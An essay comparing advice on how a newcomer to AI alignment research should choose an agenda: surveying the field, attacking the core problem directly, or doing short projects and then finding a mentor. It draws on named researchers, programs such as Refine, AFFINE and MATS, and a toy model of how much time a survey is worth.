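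Surveying the field can also leave Ruth unknown to employers, though less so if she publishes her notes. Wentworth relays a fund manager's view that people usually won alignment grants with a trusted reference, an unusually clear application or public writing that showed they understood the problem. He expected most newcomers to rely on public writing. But he was describing grants in 2021, when money was plentiful, and employers now put more weight on a colleague's endorsement.

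Searching for the right agenda can also paralyze people, as Nanda found when he was a student. Joining an agenda did not end his doubts, and in a 2023 comment on *AGI safety career advice* he wrote that he had strong opinions when advising others but could easily fall into "random spirals of doubt" about his own work. Wentworth's standard for funding is a more reasonable point at which to stop searching. He thought grantmakers cared less about whether an applicant had taken the right side in the field's debates than about whether the research had some plausible path to being useful. Ruth can stop reading when she can describe such a path for one agenda and name the assumption most likely to make it fail.

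The hardest objection to answer is that a novice may rank agendas by how well people write about them. Mathematics can mislead her as easily as good prose can, and Ngo warns that it can hide the lack of any core intuition for why a direction should succeed. Putting every agenda into the same one-page form would reduce the advantage of good writing, but it would not help with ideas that nobody has written up clearly. Arb Research's reviewers also found few technical critiques, so for many agendas Ruth will have only the supporters' account. The reviewers say one purpose of their list is to help people find whom to talk to "for actual information". Ruth could ask each of those people which idea in their area most deserves a paper and doesn't have one.

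## The case for starting from the problem itself

Problem-first advisers think Ruth could survey the field carefully and still misunderstand the problem. Every agenda starts from somebody's description of what makes alignment hard. If all of those descriptions leave out the hard part, she won't find it by comparing six agendas or by joining one. Wentworth also thinks the current frames are inadequate, but he tells newcomers to read widely. Problem-first advisers want newcomers to attempt the problem before they read much about it.

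Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT online) worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years. His post *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) is for people who have decided to try to work out how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, so that it does what people want. He doesn't recommend this work, because he thinks stopping the development of AGI matters more. He wrote the post quickly, and warns that it is not the consensus view and that he gives no evidence for it.

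In the discussion under the post, he compares the task to reaching the moon from ancient Greece. He likens most current alignment research to drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability to learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses. He compares agent foundations to mathematicians playing around, which does lead to calculus, but only after a very long time. He thinks nobody yet has an approach that would work soon enough, so he is not simply telling Ruth to pick a theoretical agenda over an experimental one. He also thinks a mentor would mostly teach her to do the kind of research he compares to sketching.

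The researcher Lucius Bushnaq has a related complaint about the existing programs. In a comment on a funding proposal in early 2026, he wrote that the MATS graduates he talks to often seem not to have heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. This is one person's impression, but it would be easy to check by asking graduates.

### Undoing deference

TsviBT tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions. He considers this deference normal and often necessary, but thinks it will keep them from contributing much to the core problems. He advises them to find out where they are deferring, then doubt and investigate those beliefs one by one. He worries most about background beliefs, because they determine what a person investigates. People can go for years without questioning such a belief, and by then all their work depends on it.

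Suppose Ruth writes down why she leans toward interpretability. She believes that dangerous AI will resemble today's language models, that researchers will be able to read its plans from its internal states, and that somebody will act on what they find. She took the first belief from a course and the second from a blog, and she has never thought about the third. She can't settle all three, but she can spend a week on the one that would most change her plans if it were false.

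In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), TsviBT describes his own deference to Yudkowsky. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. When people asked him why, he said it would reveal which kinds of agent are possible, which would help people set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did. He thinks deference to Yudkowsky led the whole group to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. Since nobody can avoid deferring altogether, he asks people to say openly when they defer.

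Wei Dai, who had criticized Yudkowsky's strategy years earlier, objected that people planning a career in AI safety could have become experts on the strategic questions first. TsviBT answered that becoming an expert on even one of them would take at least a career, and that he couldn't have done it as "just a kid starting to think" about how to help. This is fair, but it applies to Ruth too. In a year she might stop deferring on one or two questions, but she will probably have to take someone's word for which ones matter.

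TsviBT also warns against a lazy kind of doubt. People who have heard they should question assumptions often ask what alignment even is, because it is the easiest question of that kind to ask. He thinks they often ask it to avoid hearing a lesson someone in the field is trying to teach them.

He suggests reading little beyond Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment, because he thinks the field has failed even to state its problems well: "you cannot go out and read about what the problems are." This is an odd list for someone who wants to defer less. Yudkowsky has one of the most distinctive frames in the field, and a beginner who reads almost nobody else will have little to compare it with. Ruth should at least add an author who disagrees with Yudkowsky.

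### Building and breaking a proposal

One of the most important pieces of advice in TsviBT's post is to play the builder/breaker game far more than a newcomer normally would. The name comes from an ARC report in which an imaginary Builder proposes ways to elicit a model's knowledge and a Breaker looks for cases where each proposal fails.

*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) turns the game into instructions for beginners. The builder writes down a plausible story about how people might avoid a disaster from AGI. The breaker fills in the details until it becomes clear how the story fails. If the builder can repair the proposal, they repeat the process; otherwise, they start on a new one. Players may use only their own understanding, so they can't offer "smart people believe this would work" as an argument.

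The post's example begins with an oracle, a system that only makes predictions. The builder argues that an oracle would be very useful and, having no aims, would have no reason to act against anyone. The breaker asks what people would do with it, since a rival company could build an AI that acts in the world six months later, and that AI could still cause a catastrophe. The builder then proposes using the oracle to warn people about dangerous research programs and to predict what would persuade the researchers to stop.

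The example ends there, but Ruth can take it further. To predict what would persuade someone, the oracle has to search for words that change people's behavior, and its users will then say those words because the oracle chose them. The repair solved the problem of the rival company by letting the oracle affect the world through its users, which the oracle was supposed to avoid. The builder can therefore no longer argue that it is safe because it only predicts.

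TsviBT wants beginners to work on full proposals because otherwise they won't learn about what he calls shell games, in which the difficulty is always in whichever part of the proposal nobody is looking at. Someone who had studied only the oracle's predictions would not have noticed the difficulty reappear in the advice.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski makes the milder suggestion of playing the game on the whole problem "at least for a little while" before settling on a part. Researchers recognize a list of sub-problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But there is no specific plan for combining the solutions, so a researcher who picks one sub-problem can't be very confident that solving it will help. TsviBT wants newcomers to work on the whole problem this way five or ten times as much as they otherwise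 would, beginning with five broken proposals, which would take Ruth two weeks at two working days each.

*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* presents the game as a substitute for missing feedback. Trainee scientists usually develop good intuitions by testing their ideas against reality, but nobody can experiment on an AGI that does not exist. The game uses arguments instead of experiments, and the breaker's arguments can be wrong too.

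A commenter under Demski's post thought the game encourages this mistake. If researchers reward an AI for approaching a diamond, a breaker will point out that the AI might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and may conclude that such training can't work. The commenter would rather ask which conditions lead to each result, and thought experiments could already narrow that down. The commenter argued that people who abandon every approach with a conceivable flaw end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Demski replied that the builder can answer the breaker with such arguments, and suggested that the fault might lie in how he applied the method.

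Beginners are probably the most likely to apply it badly. Ruth has trained few models, so she can't easily tell a likely failure from a merely conceivable one, and if she plays both roles, nobody will correct her. A few months of experiments would make her a better breaker.

### Five people without assigned mentors

In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, a three-month program that tried to train researchers to start their own agendas, at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he did this because almost every program that trained people for conceptual work relied on established researchers as mentors. Newcomers therefore picked up "ontological commitments", which are assumptions about what kinds of things the problem consists of, and later found it hard to explore a very different approach. He cited MATS, which was designed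 as an apprenticeship, as one example.

Refine's five participants had no assigned mentor with a topic to pass on. Shimi acted as a generalist who was supposed to see the value and the faults in almost any approach. He planned two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can learn about alignment. For the other ten weeks, participants would propose ideas, discuss them with him and write them up.

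In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), written a few weeks after the program ended, Shimi scored the program 0 out of 5. He had wanted researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an idea. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, the work of recruiting and supporting researchers, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly.

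Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that supply many alignment researchers. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for traits such as coming up with one's own ideas and coping with the strain of independent work, because every participant needed to improve on at least one.

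His last complaint was that the program should have started with more explicit exercises, with finding holes in models of alignment, and with "a sweeping tour of the state of the art". The first two resemble builder/breaker. The third is a survey of existing work, which is surprising because he had organized the program to avoid inherited frames.

Shimi also reports that the group mostly discussed two of his own concepts and gave feedback on ideas. Even a mentor who sets no topic has a way of framing the problem, and five people with the same mentor would have found his framing hard to avoid.

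He also came to doubt his goal of producing new researchers with new directions, because it meant leaving them to work out what needs to be done to solve alignment. He thought he should work on that himself, and he planned no second cohort.

Joe Collman thought the score was too harsh when he discussed Refine in 2024, in the comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a report by yams, Carson Jones and colleagues at MATS. He expected very few people to find a radically new direction even in a program that did everything right, and thought the most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. He also called the three months clearly too short, but he would set a high bar for anyone running a much longer program, since participants might do better elsewhere.

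Five people are also too few to measure a success rate. If each had a 20 percent chance of producing a radically different agenda, there would still be about a one in three chance that all five failed (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For that chance to fall to 5 percent, each person would need about a 45 percent chance of success, far more than Collman expected.

Two participants were later on the founding teams of new organizations. Tamsin Leake started an agent foundations group and wrote in *Orthogonal* that it largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel joined the core team of Timaeus, which contributes to an agenda established by the mathematician Daniel Murfet. Shimi could not have counted either in 2022, and both look like the variations Collman had in mind. Refine may deserve little credit, because some participants were already working in alignment when they arrived.

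### A month of peer teaching

From 28 April to 28 May 2026, AFFINE hosted thirty participants at a chateau in the Czech countryside. Its call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, described the seminar as a time for learning, not novel research. Participants studied a topic until they understood it well enough to teach it, and they used an app to advertise what they could explain. Mentors including Demski and Ngo gave talks and advice, but participants learned mostly from each other.

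In its retrospective, AFFINE argues that short programs force people to accept a frame too early. Most programs require finished work within months. In a field without a settled frame, the only predictable way to finish something presentable that quickly is to accept an existing frame and solve puzzles inside it, which Kuhn called normal science. Funders reward such work because they can judge it easily, so newcomers who might have worked on foundations move to easier sub-problems.

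This seems true of a first project. In a 12-week interpretability stream, Ruth would have little time to question whether detectors are worth building. But a researcher can accept a project's framing for three months and question it later, and AFFINE offers no evidence about how many do.

AFFINE's organizers found it hard to remove the pressure to produce. They told participants that nobody would judge their output, but participants didn't believe them. One participant, commenting on the retrospective, described a mandatory session halfway through at which the organizers told everyone to stop because they were far too focused on presentable work. The participants had some reason to be suspicious, since the call for applications had said that about ten of them would go on to a year-long fellowship if funding allowed.

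AFFINE also argues that AI is taking over the work people do within settled frames. Models are already very good at well-specified problems with clearly checkable answers, such as coding and technical mathematics. The organizers expect models to keep improving faster at research inside a frame than without one, because good work inside a frame is easier to reward. They quote Demski, who felt that with Claude 4.8 he could "just keep going and keep making progress". If AI companies then hand alignment research to such systems, progress will depend on people who can find the right questions.

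Employers similarly told MATS Research that they expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable. The organizers also claim that AI will remain worse at finding frames, but this is a forecast. They point out that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work you could not do yourself, which is a reason to learn research inside a frame as well. If AI systems run most interpretability experiments, somebody will have to recognize the unsound ones, and Ruth is more likely to learn how in an interpretability stream than at a whiteboard in Bohemia.

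Participants rated the month highly. On a ten-point scale, they gave an average of 9.1 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its impact on their model of the alignment problem. They rated its long-term impact at 8 for productivity and 8.1 for mental state, although only a month had passed.

These ratings show that participants were glad they went and believed the month had changed how they think, but not that anyone's model became more accurate. A person who had picked up a persuasive but mistaken frame would also report a large impact. There was also no comparison group, so the same thirty people might have given similar scores to a month at another program. Shimi gave Refine a zero even though all its participants said they would highly recommend it and that it was more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

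AFFINE's organizers say the numbers don't matter. They would judge the seminar by how freely participants learned to think, but they admit, "We can't measure that". They could measure something close to it at the second seminar, planned for January, by asking applicants to find flaws in a few alignment proposals beforehand and in new ones six months later. Outside researchers could grade the answers without knowing who attended, and applicants who narrowly missed a place could be the comparison group.

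### Newcomers without supervision

The usual objection to starting from the problem is that unsupervised newcomers rarely produce usable work. AFFINE's organizers largely agreed in their funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). They thought it "very likely" that none of their fellows would produce any clearly promising research. They hoped instead for people who understood the problem, could explain it to governments, or could later start good organizations.

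Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research and later mentored at AFFINE, wrote in a comment on the proposal that the main difficulty was getting beginners to seriously try to solve the hard problems. Some get distracted by a tractable problem that doesn't matter much. Others study linear algebra, which may be hard but has a clear path. Problem-first advisers blame mentors and funders for steering people toward easier problems, but Mayer's students apparently turned away from the hard problems on their own.

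Ngo, who also commented, thought the emphasis on difficulty could be part of the trouble. In his view, people who tell themselves they must solve an extremely difficult problem are not in a good state to think of promising directions. He wanted participants to leave with a sense of why alignment is interesting.

TsviBT still sees a role for mentors. He says they should give motivated beginners firm but very abstract advice, as a climbing coach might tell someone to try more varied methods without saying where to put a foot. Such advice might have kept Mayer's students on the hard problem without giving them a frame, but it would not help Ruth find the bug in her code.

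He also wants funders to support talented newcomers who try to approach the core problems independently, even if this takes a lot of money away from existing research. In the discussion under *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, he argued that funders overlook such people because everyone around them treats the work as unimportant, and that few newcomers therefore attempt it, which leaves few to fund. One of the report's authors doubted that, even with far more money to give, paying promising young researchers for one to three years with no questions asked would work if they lacked good mentors and useful feedback.

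The same author suggested an exploratory PhD, which can provide several years of funding and a supervisor who leaves the student alone. TsviBT looked at a list of professors interested in AI safety and guessed that "maybe 1.5ish" of the dozen or so he knew something about would happily support a student like that.

He doesn't expect most newcomers to succeed. He thinks the obvious test of whether someone can contribute is to pay them to investigate from scratch for one to four years, and he guesses that most people would notice fairly quickly if they were making no progress. So he and the MATS author disagree mainly about whether the rare successes would justify the cost, and nobody knows how rare they are. AFFINE asked for about $180,000 to run its one-month program and up to $1.6 million to extend it to a year for about ten people. As with Nanda's ten agendas, the field can bear that risk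 more easily than Ruth can.

TsviBT has suggested a part-time version to about ten people: take another job and spend five hours a week on alignment from scratch, then do more if they make progress. Five hours a week is about 250 hours a year, or six full-time weeks. He doesn't know whether this has worked for any of them, though he and a colleague at MIRI may have started roughly this way. He guesses that people usually adopt their employer's opinions or lose the energy that serious investigation needs.

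He accepts that many readers will decide not to do the work. He would rather they tell themselves "I don't want to pay that really high price" than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves it addresses the hard parts.

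## The case for a short survey, then small projects, then a mentor

Advisers who favor a staged approach think that a new researcher needs to read, experiment and work under a mentor, and that the order and length of these stages matter more than deciding which one is best. A month of reading can prepare Ruth for her first experiments, but a year would mostly delay them.

Neel Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) gives a detailed plan of this kind. Nanda, who by then was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had mentored 50 junior researchers, tells newcomers to learn the bare minimum as fast as they can and pick up the rest by doing research.

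### From a month of basics to two-week sprints

The first stage lasts at most a month, or about 200 working hours. Ruth would code a small language model from scratch, brush up her linear algebra, and learn a few standard techniques well enough to use each on a simple model. One is activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Nanda wants breadth here, so Ruth should skim most papers, read at least one closely, and move on when the month is up, even though she won't feel ready. He thinks academic types often make the mistake of reading for months before they write any code.

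Ruth then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. She might rebuild a published detector of true and false statements on a newer model and then try to break it. If she learns nothing in two hours, she tries another approach, and after two or three dead ends she can pick another problem. At the end of each project, she spends at least an hour working out what went well and what she would do differently.

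After that, she works in sprints of one to two weeks and decides after each one whether to continue. Nanda makes changing direction the default, so she continues a project only if it looks really promising. This keeps her from spending six months on her first ambitious idea, which she chose when her judgment was weakest.

In the 12 weeks that a fellowship takes, Ruth could finish the month of basics, five three-day projects and three or four sprints. She would know less about any one question than a fellow would and have no mentor to vouch for her. But she could publish a write-up of her best sprint, and Nanda considers good public work a newcomer's best credential.

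### Skills that take months to test

Nanda chose this order because people learn from feedback, and some research skills get it much sooner than others.

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the main concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a direction; spotting a bad idea before working on it |
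| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Ruth can make and correct a hundred coding mistakes in a month, but if she needs three months to find out whether a research question was worth asking, she gets only four such lessons a year. Nanda therefore tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first. They can "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

He also warns that beginners often become confident in their ideas well before they can recognize the bad ones. Pursuing a bad idea does little damage if it wastes only three days, which is a good reason to do small projects before large ones.

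Nanda expected his advice on AI tools to go out of date quickly. In 2025 he told learners to use chatbots as tutors but write the tutorial code themselves. Coding agents can now do much more of a small replication on their own, so Ruth could fit in more projects but would learn less about debugging from each. She would need the slower skills sooner than his timetable suggests.

### Learning to predict a mentor

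Nanda doesn't want Ruth to put off looking for a mentor. He says finding one should be a major priority and that taste is much faster to learn with one. He wrote most of his plan for readers who don't have a mentor yet, and an unknown newcomer can earn one by doing small projects. If a good interpretability researcher offered to supervise Ruth in her first week, his argument would give her no reason to refuse.

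He suggests writing to a paper's first author rather than to a famous researcher, and asking for a chat about their work before asking for mentorship. He also warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad taste, but leaves readers to decide what to do about that. Ruth would find a mentor's taste hard to judge, since she needs a mentor partly because her own taste is undeveloped.

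A mentor can help a lot in little time. Neel Nanda offers each pair of fellows in his MATS stream an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over a 12-week program (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, 2025). He explains that taste takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use. A supervisor may need only a few minutes to see that a pair should abandon an experiment they would otherwise have spent two weeks on.

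Nanda's exercises for acquiring taste, partly inspired by Chris Olah, consist of imitating a mentor's judgment. Before each meeting, Ruth writes down her questions and predicts her mentor's answers. When an answer surprises her, she asks how her mentor reached it. She also rates a list of research ideas out of ten before looking at her mentor's ratings, and they discuss the largest differences. Ten predictions a week would give her 120 comparisons in a fellowship, while she might learn about one or two ideas from her own projects.

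However, these comparisons measure how well she predicts her mentor. If the mentor's taste is bad, she will learn it just as quickly. Even good taste goes out of date. Nanda now describes several once-popular topics as fads, including two he has worked on himself. These are the study of toy models trained on artificial mathematical tasks and small refinements to sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a model's internal state into parts people may be able to interpret. An apprentice who learned to match his ratings a few years earlier, before he gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering, would now rate some ideas much higher than he does.

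Another of his exercises depends less on the mentor. Ruth reads the introduction to a paper, predicts the methods and results, and then reads on to check her predictions against the actual experiments. But journals and conferences publish more successes than failures, so she may become too optimistic about which ideas work.

### Breadth within one agenda

In her first month, Ruth surveys interpretability. She compares techniques for studying a model's internals, but she doesn't ask whether studying them is the best way to make AI safe. Nanda raises that question near the end, in his career advice. He lists evaluations, control and scalable oversight as other important areas, and calls the last two neglected compared with interpretability. He suggests that people motivated by safety check whether a more neglected area appeals to them. If Ruth follows his stages in order, she will have spent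 about two months on interpretability before she reaches this advice.

In a comment on *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a recent graduate asked whether a newcomer should spend hours, days or weeks on "Stage 0", choosing an agenda. Nanda didn't give a figure. He thought one of the best ways to explore was to try learning some of the basics, and that a weekend project would teach people more about whether they wanted to do interpretability than a lot of reading and thinking. But he added that trying things is less helpful for someone whose priority is to think deeply about theories of change.

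Because of that exception, Ruth has to add a separate period of reading and conversation to Nanda's plan if she wants to compare agendas by their value as well as their fit.

In its winter 2023–24 program, MATS gave these two kinds of preparation to different people. Nanda's scholars did a month of remote training and a research sprint, while the others attended discussions of AI safety strategy. The two groups had different mentors and topics, so one could not tell from their later work which preparation was better, but a staged plan could include both.

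### Trying agendas by working in them

Nanda's own route was more varied than Ruth's would be under his plan. When he graduated, he could have gone into quantitative finance, which he saw as a safe default, but he realized he could explore AI safety for a year or two and still go back. By his account, he did three internships, working on theory at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, fairness and bias at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He finished the year with several job offers.

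He tried both theory and experiments before he committed to interpretability. But his supervisor, colleagues, institution and topic all changed at once, so it would have been hard to judge the agenda separately from the team. He also covered only a small part of the field, since few people would count fairness and bias among the main rival alignment agendas.

Many doctoral programs in the laboratory sciences build this kind of sampling into the first year through laboratory rotations. A student spends several weeks in one research group, then moves to another, before settling with one supervisor. According to Georgetown University's *Research Rotations*, pharmacology students there rotate to find a suitable advisor, learn methods, and see a range of technical and conceptual approaches. Nobody expects them to complete a project during a rotation.

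For *Doctoral student experiences in biological sciences laboratory rotations*, Maher, Wofford and colleagues (2019) interviewed 42 students at nine well-funded American universities. The students' programs required at least two rotations, usually three, of seven to ten weeks each. Some students changed their scientific interests significantly after a single rotation. One had always said she would never do a certain type of science, but she loved her rotation in a lab that did it and stayed there.

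Many of the students cared at least as much about the people as about the science. One argued that someone who gets along with the people in a lab "can learn to love the research". This may be sensible in biology, where a student can choose among many labs doing useful work. It is riskier in a field where nine of ten agendas might be worthless, as in Nanda's toy example. Ruth could come to believe in an agenda because she liked the people working on it.

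Researchers still don't know whether rotations lead students to choose better supervisors. Maher and colleagues left it to future studies to compare dropout, time to completion and later productivity across programs with different rotation systems. *Examining Black and Latinx STEM graduate students’ laboratory rotation experiences* (2024), a case study of four students, describes rotations as "largely unexplored in the academic literature".

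Some indirect evidence suggests that the match matters. *Choosing to succeed?* (2025) cites research in which doctoral students who helped choose their supervisors were more satisfied and made more progress. Bahnson and Abane, in *Beyond attrition* (2026), surveyed 269 engineering doctoral students and found that the quality of the advisor relationship accounted for 12 percent of the variation in how much they had considered leaving. But students can choose a supervisor without rotating, and those who already want to leave may judge their advisors more harshly.

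Comparing similar programs in one field, by counting how many students later change labs, would be a better test than comparing whole disciplines. Official rotation programs are common in biology and chemistry and rare in physics, according to Physics Today's *PhD student adviser pairing is critical*, but these fields differ in many other ways.

A single supervisor can also offer a trial without a formal program. *The 2025 ISCB Overton Prize Award* profiles James Zou, who has each prospective doctoral student work with him on a mini-project for two to three months. The student and Zou can then see whether their research styles and tastes fit before committing to a PhD.

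### Slow agendas and scarce places

Sampling through short projects favors agendas that give quick results. Suppose Ruth spends a week building a detector, a week testing whether one model can catch another's sabotage, and a week trying to define what an agent is. She will probably finish with a working detector, a rough result about sabotage, and several rejected definitions. She could have guessed in advance that the work on agents would look worst after a week, and she still won't know which agenda would do the most good.

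Nanda's rules for stopping would strengthen this bias. He tells people to seriously consider changing direction after two days without learning anything new, but someone working on agent foundations could reasonably stay confused for two months. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he says he wrote his advice for an interpretability audience and hopes it will help in any empirical science "with short feedback loops".

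For a slow agenda, Ruth could instead work through a known proof and explain to someone in the area which assumption the proof relies on most. Within days she would have some idea of whether she could follow this kind of thinking and whether she enjoyed it. She would have to judge the agenda's value some other way.

Short sprints are also poor practice for starting a new agenda, because a person who changes projects every fortnight never sees what becomes of an idea after a year. In a July 2025 interview, Nanda told Wiblin that the field still needs people who can set agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this than a company because students can do more or less what they want. He advised looking closely at the supervisor, since the most famous ones are often too busy to supervise well. He also thought students should feel free to leave early for something better.

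The other objection is that few newcomers can get several placements. Three placements of 10 to 12 weeks, the length given in MATS's *Summer 2026*, would take 30 to 36 weeks, not counting the gaps between them. Biology students rotate after a doctoral program has admitted them, but Ruth would have to win each place separately. If she had a one in five chance each time, her chance of getting all three would be 1 in 125. Her real odds would be better, because a first fellowship would help her get a second, but she still couldn't plan on three. Even in biology, at least one student at every university in the study by Maher and colleagues rotated through a lab that had no permanent place for them.

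Nanda's MATS stream offers more people a shorter trial. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. About 32 of them then join a paid five-week online program. They spend three weeks part-time on preparation and small projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda takes about eight into the 12-week fellowship, based largely on their sprints. He kept the five-week format for the following summer, as he announced in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

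The median participant rated the five weeks as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In one earlier round, five people who didn't advance found other MATS mentors through taking part. Nanda acknowledges that some people find the competition very stressful. He also has much better evidence for choosing among participants than they have for choosing an agenda or mentor, because he can compare the work of 32 people while each of them tries one agenda under one mentor.

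## Where the advice conflicts and how much time a survey is worth

Advisers who seem to contradict each other are often writing for different readers. TsviBT wrote for people set on working on the core problems, Wentworth for people who want to become independent researchers, Ngo for beginners, and Nanda for people who want to do interpretability. If Ruth wants an engineering job on an interpretability team, she can follow Nanda's plan and skip TsviBT's without deciding which of them understands alignment better.

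### Research leads and research helpers

Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice for alignment researchers, makes a distinction that resolves some of the remaining conflict. Research leads propose and run projects, while research helpers carry out projects that leads have proposed. Charlie Rogers-Smith adapted the distinction in his 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, and calls helpers "contributors". Leads are useful mainly because they choose good projects, and contributors because they execute projects quickly. The roles overlap, since a lead still has to run experiments and a contributor still has to decide what to try next.

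Rogers-Smith wants people to put more effort into forming their own views the more control they have over the direction of their work. He reports that DeepMind was happy to talk to would-be contributors who knew only the basics of alignment. Such a person could do useful work without forming detailed views, but would have to trust DeepMind to choose valuable research.

So a long survey seems necessary for a future lead but a poor use of time for a future helper. But a helper also picks an agenda by accepting a job, and fast, careful engineering has no value if that agenda is worthless. Ruth would need to survey the field at least enough to decide whose judgment to rely on. She also may not stay a helper if AI takes over the experiments that helpers run, as employers expect.

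The distinction also doesn't reconcile conflicting advice for the same person. Suppose Ruth wants to do conceptual research and eventually lead it. Rogers-Smith guesses that mentorship from a strong conceptual researcher is probably better for her than a PhD, and that a good PhD is probably better than independent work. He describes MATS as a structured way to absorb a mentor's worldview. TsviBT would have her work independently to avoid absorbing a mentor's worldview.

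### Four disagreements that remain

Advisers disagree about whether a novice can tell good agendas from bad ones. Rogers-Smith writes that most researchers think most alignment research other than their own is somewhere between useless and harmful. If people with years of experience can't agree, Ruth probably won't find the best agenda by reading for three months. But he also quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who finds it "quite normal" for undergraduates to understand pretty well the areas of alignment they have looked into. These views are compatible, because understanding an agenda is easier than ranking it against others.

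They also disagree about whether anyone in the field has a workable approach. In his toy example, Nanda assumes that one of the ten researchers is right. TsviBT thinks nobody has an approach that would work soon enough. If TsviBT is right, Ruth has almost no chance of picking a worthwhile agenda, however carefully she compares them, and neither a survey nor a mentor will help much.

Researchers also disagree about how hard it is to switch later. Nanda expected he could leave his first interpretability job within a few months. Rogers-Smith worries that people will build skills for a couple of years and then never move to the most valuable work they could do, because they can easily convince themselves that their current work is helping. He thinks this can happen even on a safety team. He also quotes Shah's complaint that people enter an area, spend minutes or perhaps hours asking why anyone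 works on it, and then continue for years without looking for flaws in the answer. Shah expects this to make much of their work "orders of magnitude less useful than it could be".

Some switches are harder than others. Rogers-Smith warns that theoretical work builds fewer transferable skills than machine learning does, so Ruth could keep more useful skills from two years of interpretability than from two years of agent foundations. *Career exploration*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes academia as hard to re-enter after leaving.

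The same article reports an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt in which 22,500 people who couldn't decide whether to make a big change in their lives flipped a coin. People who made an important change reported being 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. This suggests that people who are unsure about leaving tend to stay too long, although happier people don't necessarily do more useful research.

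Finally, advisers disagree about how much time remains before AI systems can do this research without people. Three months of reading is a small part of a thirty-year career, but it is a quarter of the time left if AI systems can do the research in a year.

### How much a survey has to improve the choice

A simple model shows how these disagreements affect the value of a survey. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the probabilities it uses.

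Suppose Ruth has T months in which her research can still help, and every agenda is either worthwhile or worthless. If she starts now, she has a chance p of picking a worthwhile one, so she can expect p × T useful months. If she first surveys the field for s months and this raises her chance to q, she can expect q × (T − s). The survey pays if q × (T − s) is greater than p × T, which is the same as:

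q/p > T/(T − s)

With a starting chance of 10 percent, as in Nanda's example, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Months available (T) | Months of survey (s) | T/(T − s) | Chance the survey must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | 36/33 ≈ 1.09 | 10.9% |
| 36 | 12 | 36/24 = 1.50 | 15.0% |
| 12 | 3 | 12/9 ≈ 1.33 | 13.3% |

With three years available, a three-month survey needs to help only a little to be worth the time. If one agenda in ten is worthwhile and Ruth correctly rules out a single bad one, her chance of choosing the worthwhile one rises from 10 percent to 11.1 percent. She has to be right about the agenda she discards, but she doesn't need to know which one is best. If she discarded one at random, she would throw out the worthwhile agenda a tenth of the time, and her chance would still be 10 percent.

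In this version of the model, each bad agenda she rules out of the ten justifies spending up to a tenth of her remaining time. Ruling out five would double her chance and justify spending up to half of that time. 80,000 Hours gives the same rule for careers, saying that a person could in theory spend up to half a career searching if that would turn up a path twice as good.

### Adding a second choice

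In the model so far, Ruth stays on a worthless agenda until her time runs out. Suppose instead that she recognizes a bad agenda after 6 months and needs 3 more to move to another. Her second pick has a 20 percent chance of success, twice that of her first, because she has learned something about research by then. Suppose also that a three-month survey raises the first pick's chance from 10 to 15 percent and doesn't affect the second's.

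If she starts at once and picks well, she has 36 useful months. If she picks badly, she loses 9 months and has 27 left for the second agenda. After a survey, the corresponding figures are 33 and 24. Multiplying each by its chance gives the useful months she can expect:

| | Start at once | Survey for 3 months first |
|---|---|---|
| First agenda is worthwhile | 0.10 × 36 = 3.60 | 0.15 × 33 = 4.95 |
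| First fails, second is worthwhile | 0.90 × 0.20 × 27 = 4.86 | 0.85 × 0.20 × 24 = 4.08 |
| Total | 8.46 | 9.03 |

The survey still comes out ahead, 9.0 months to 8.5, but the gain is only about 17 days in three years. Being able to switch makes a survey less valuable, because Ruth can also learn whether an agenda is good by starting work on it. To break even, the survey now has to raise her chance of choosing a good agenda first to about 13 percent rather than 10.9, so she would have to rule out three bad agendas in ten.

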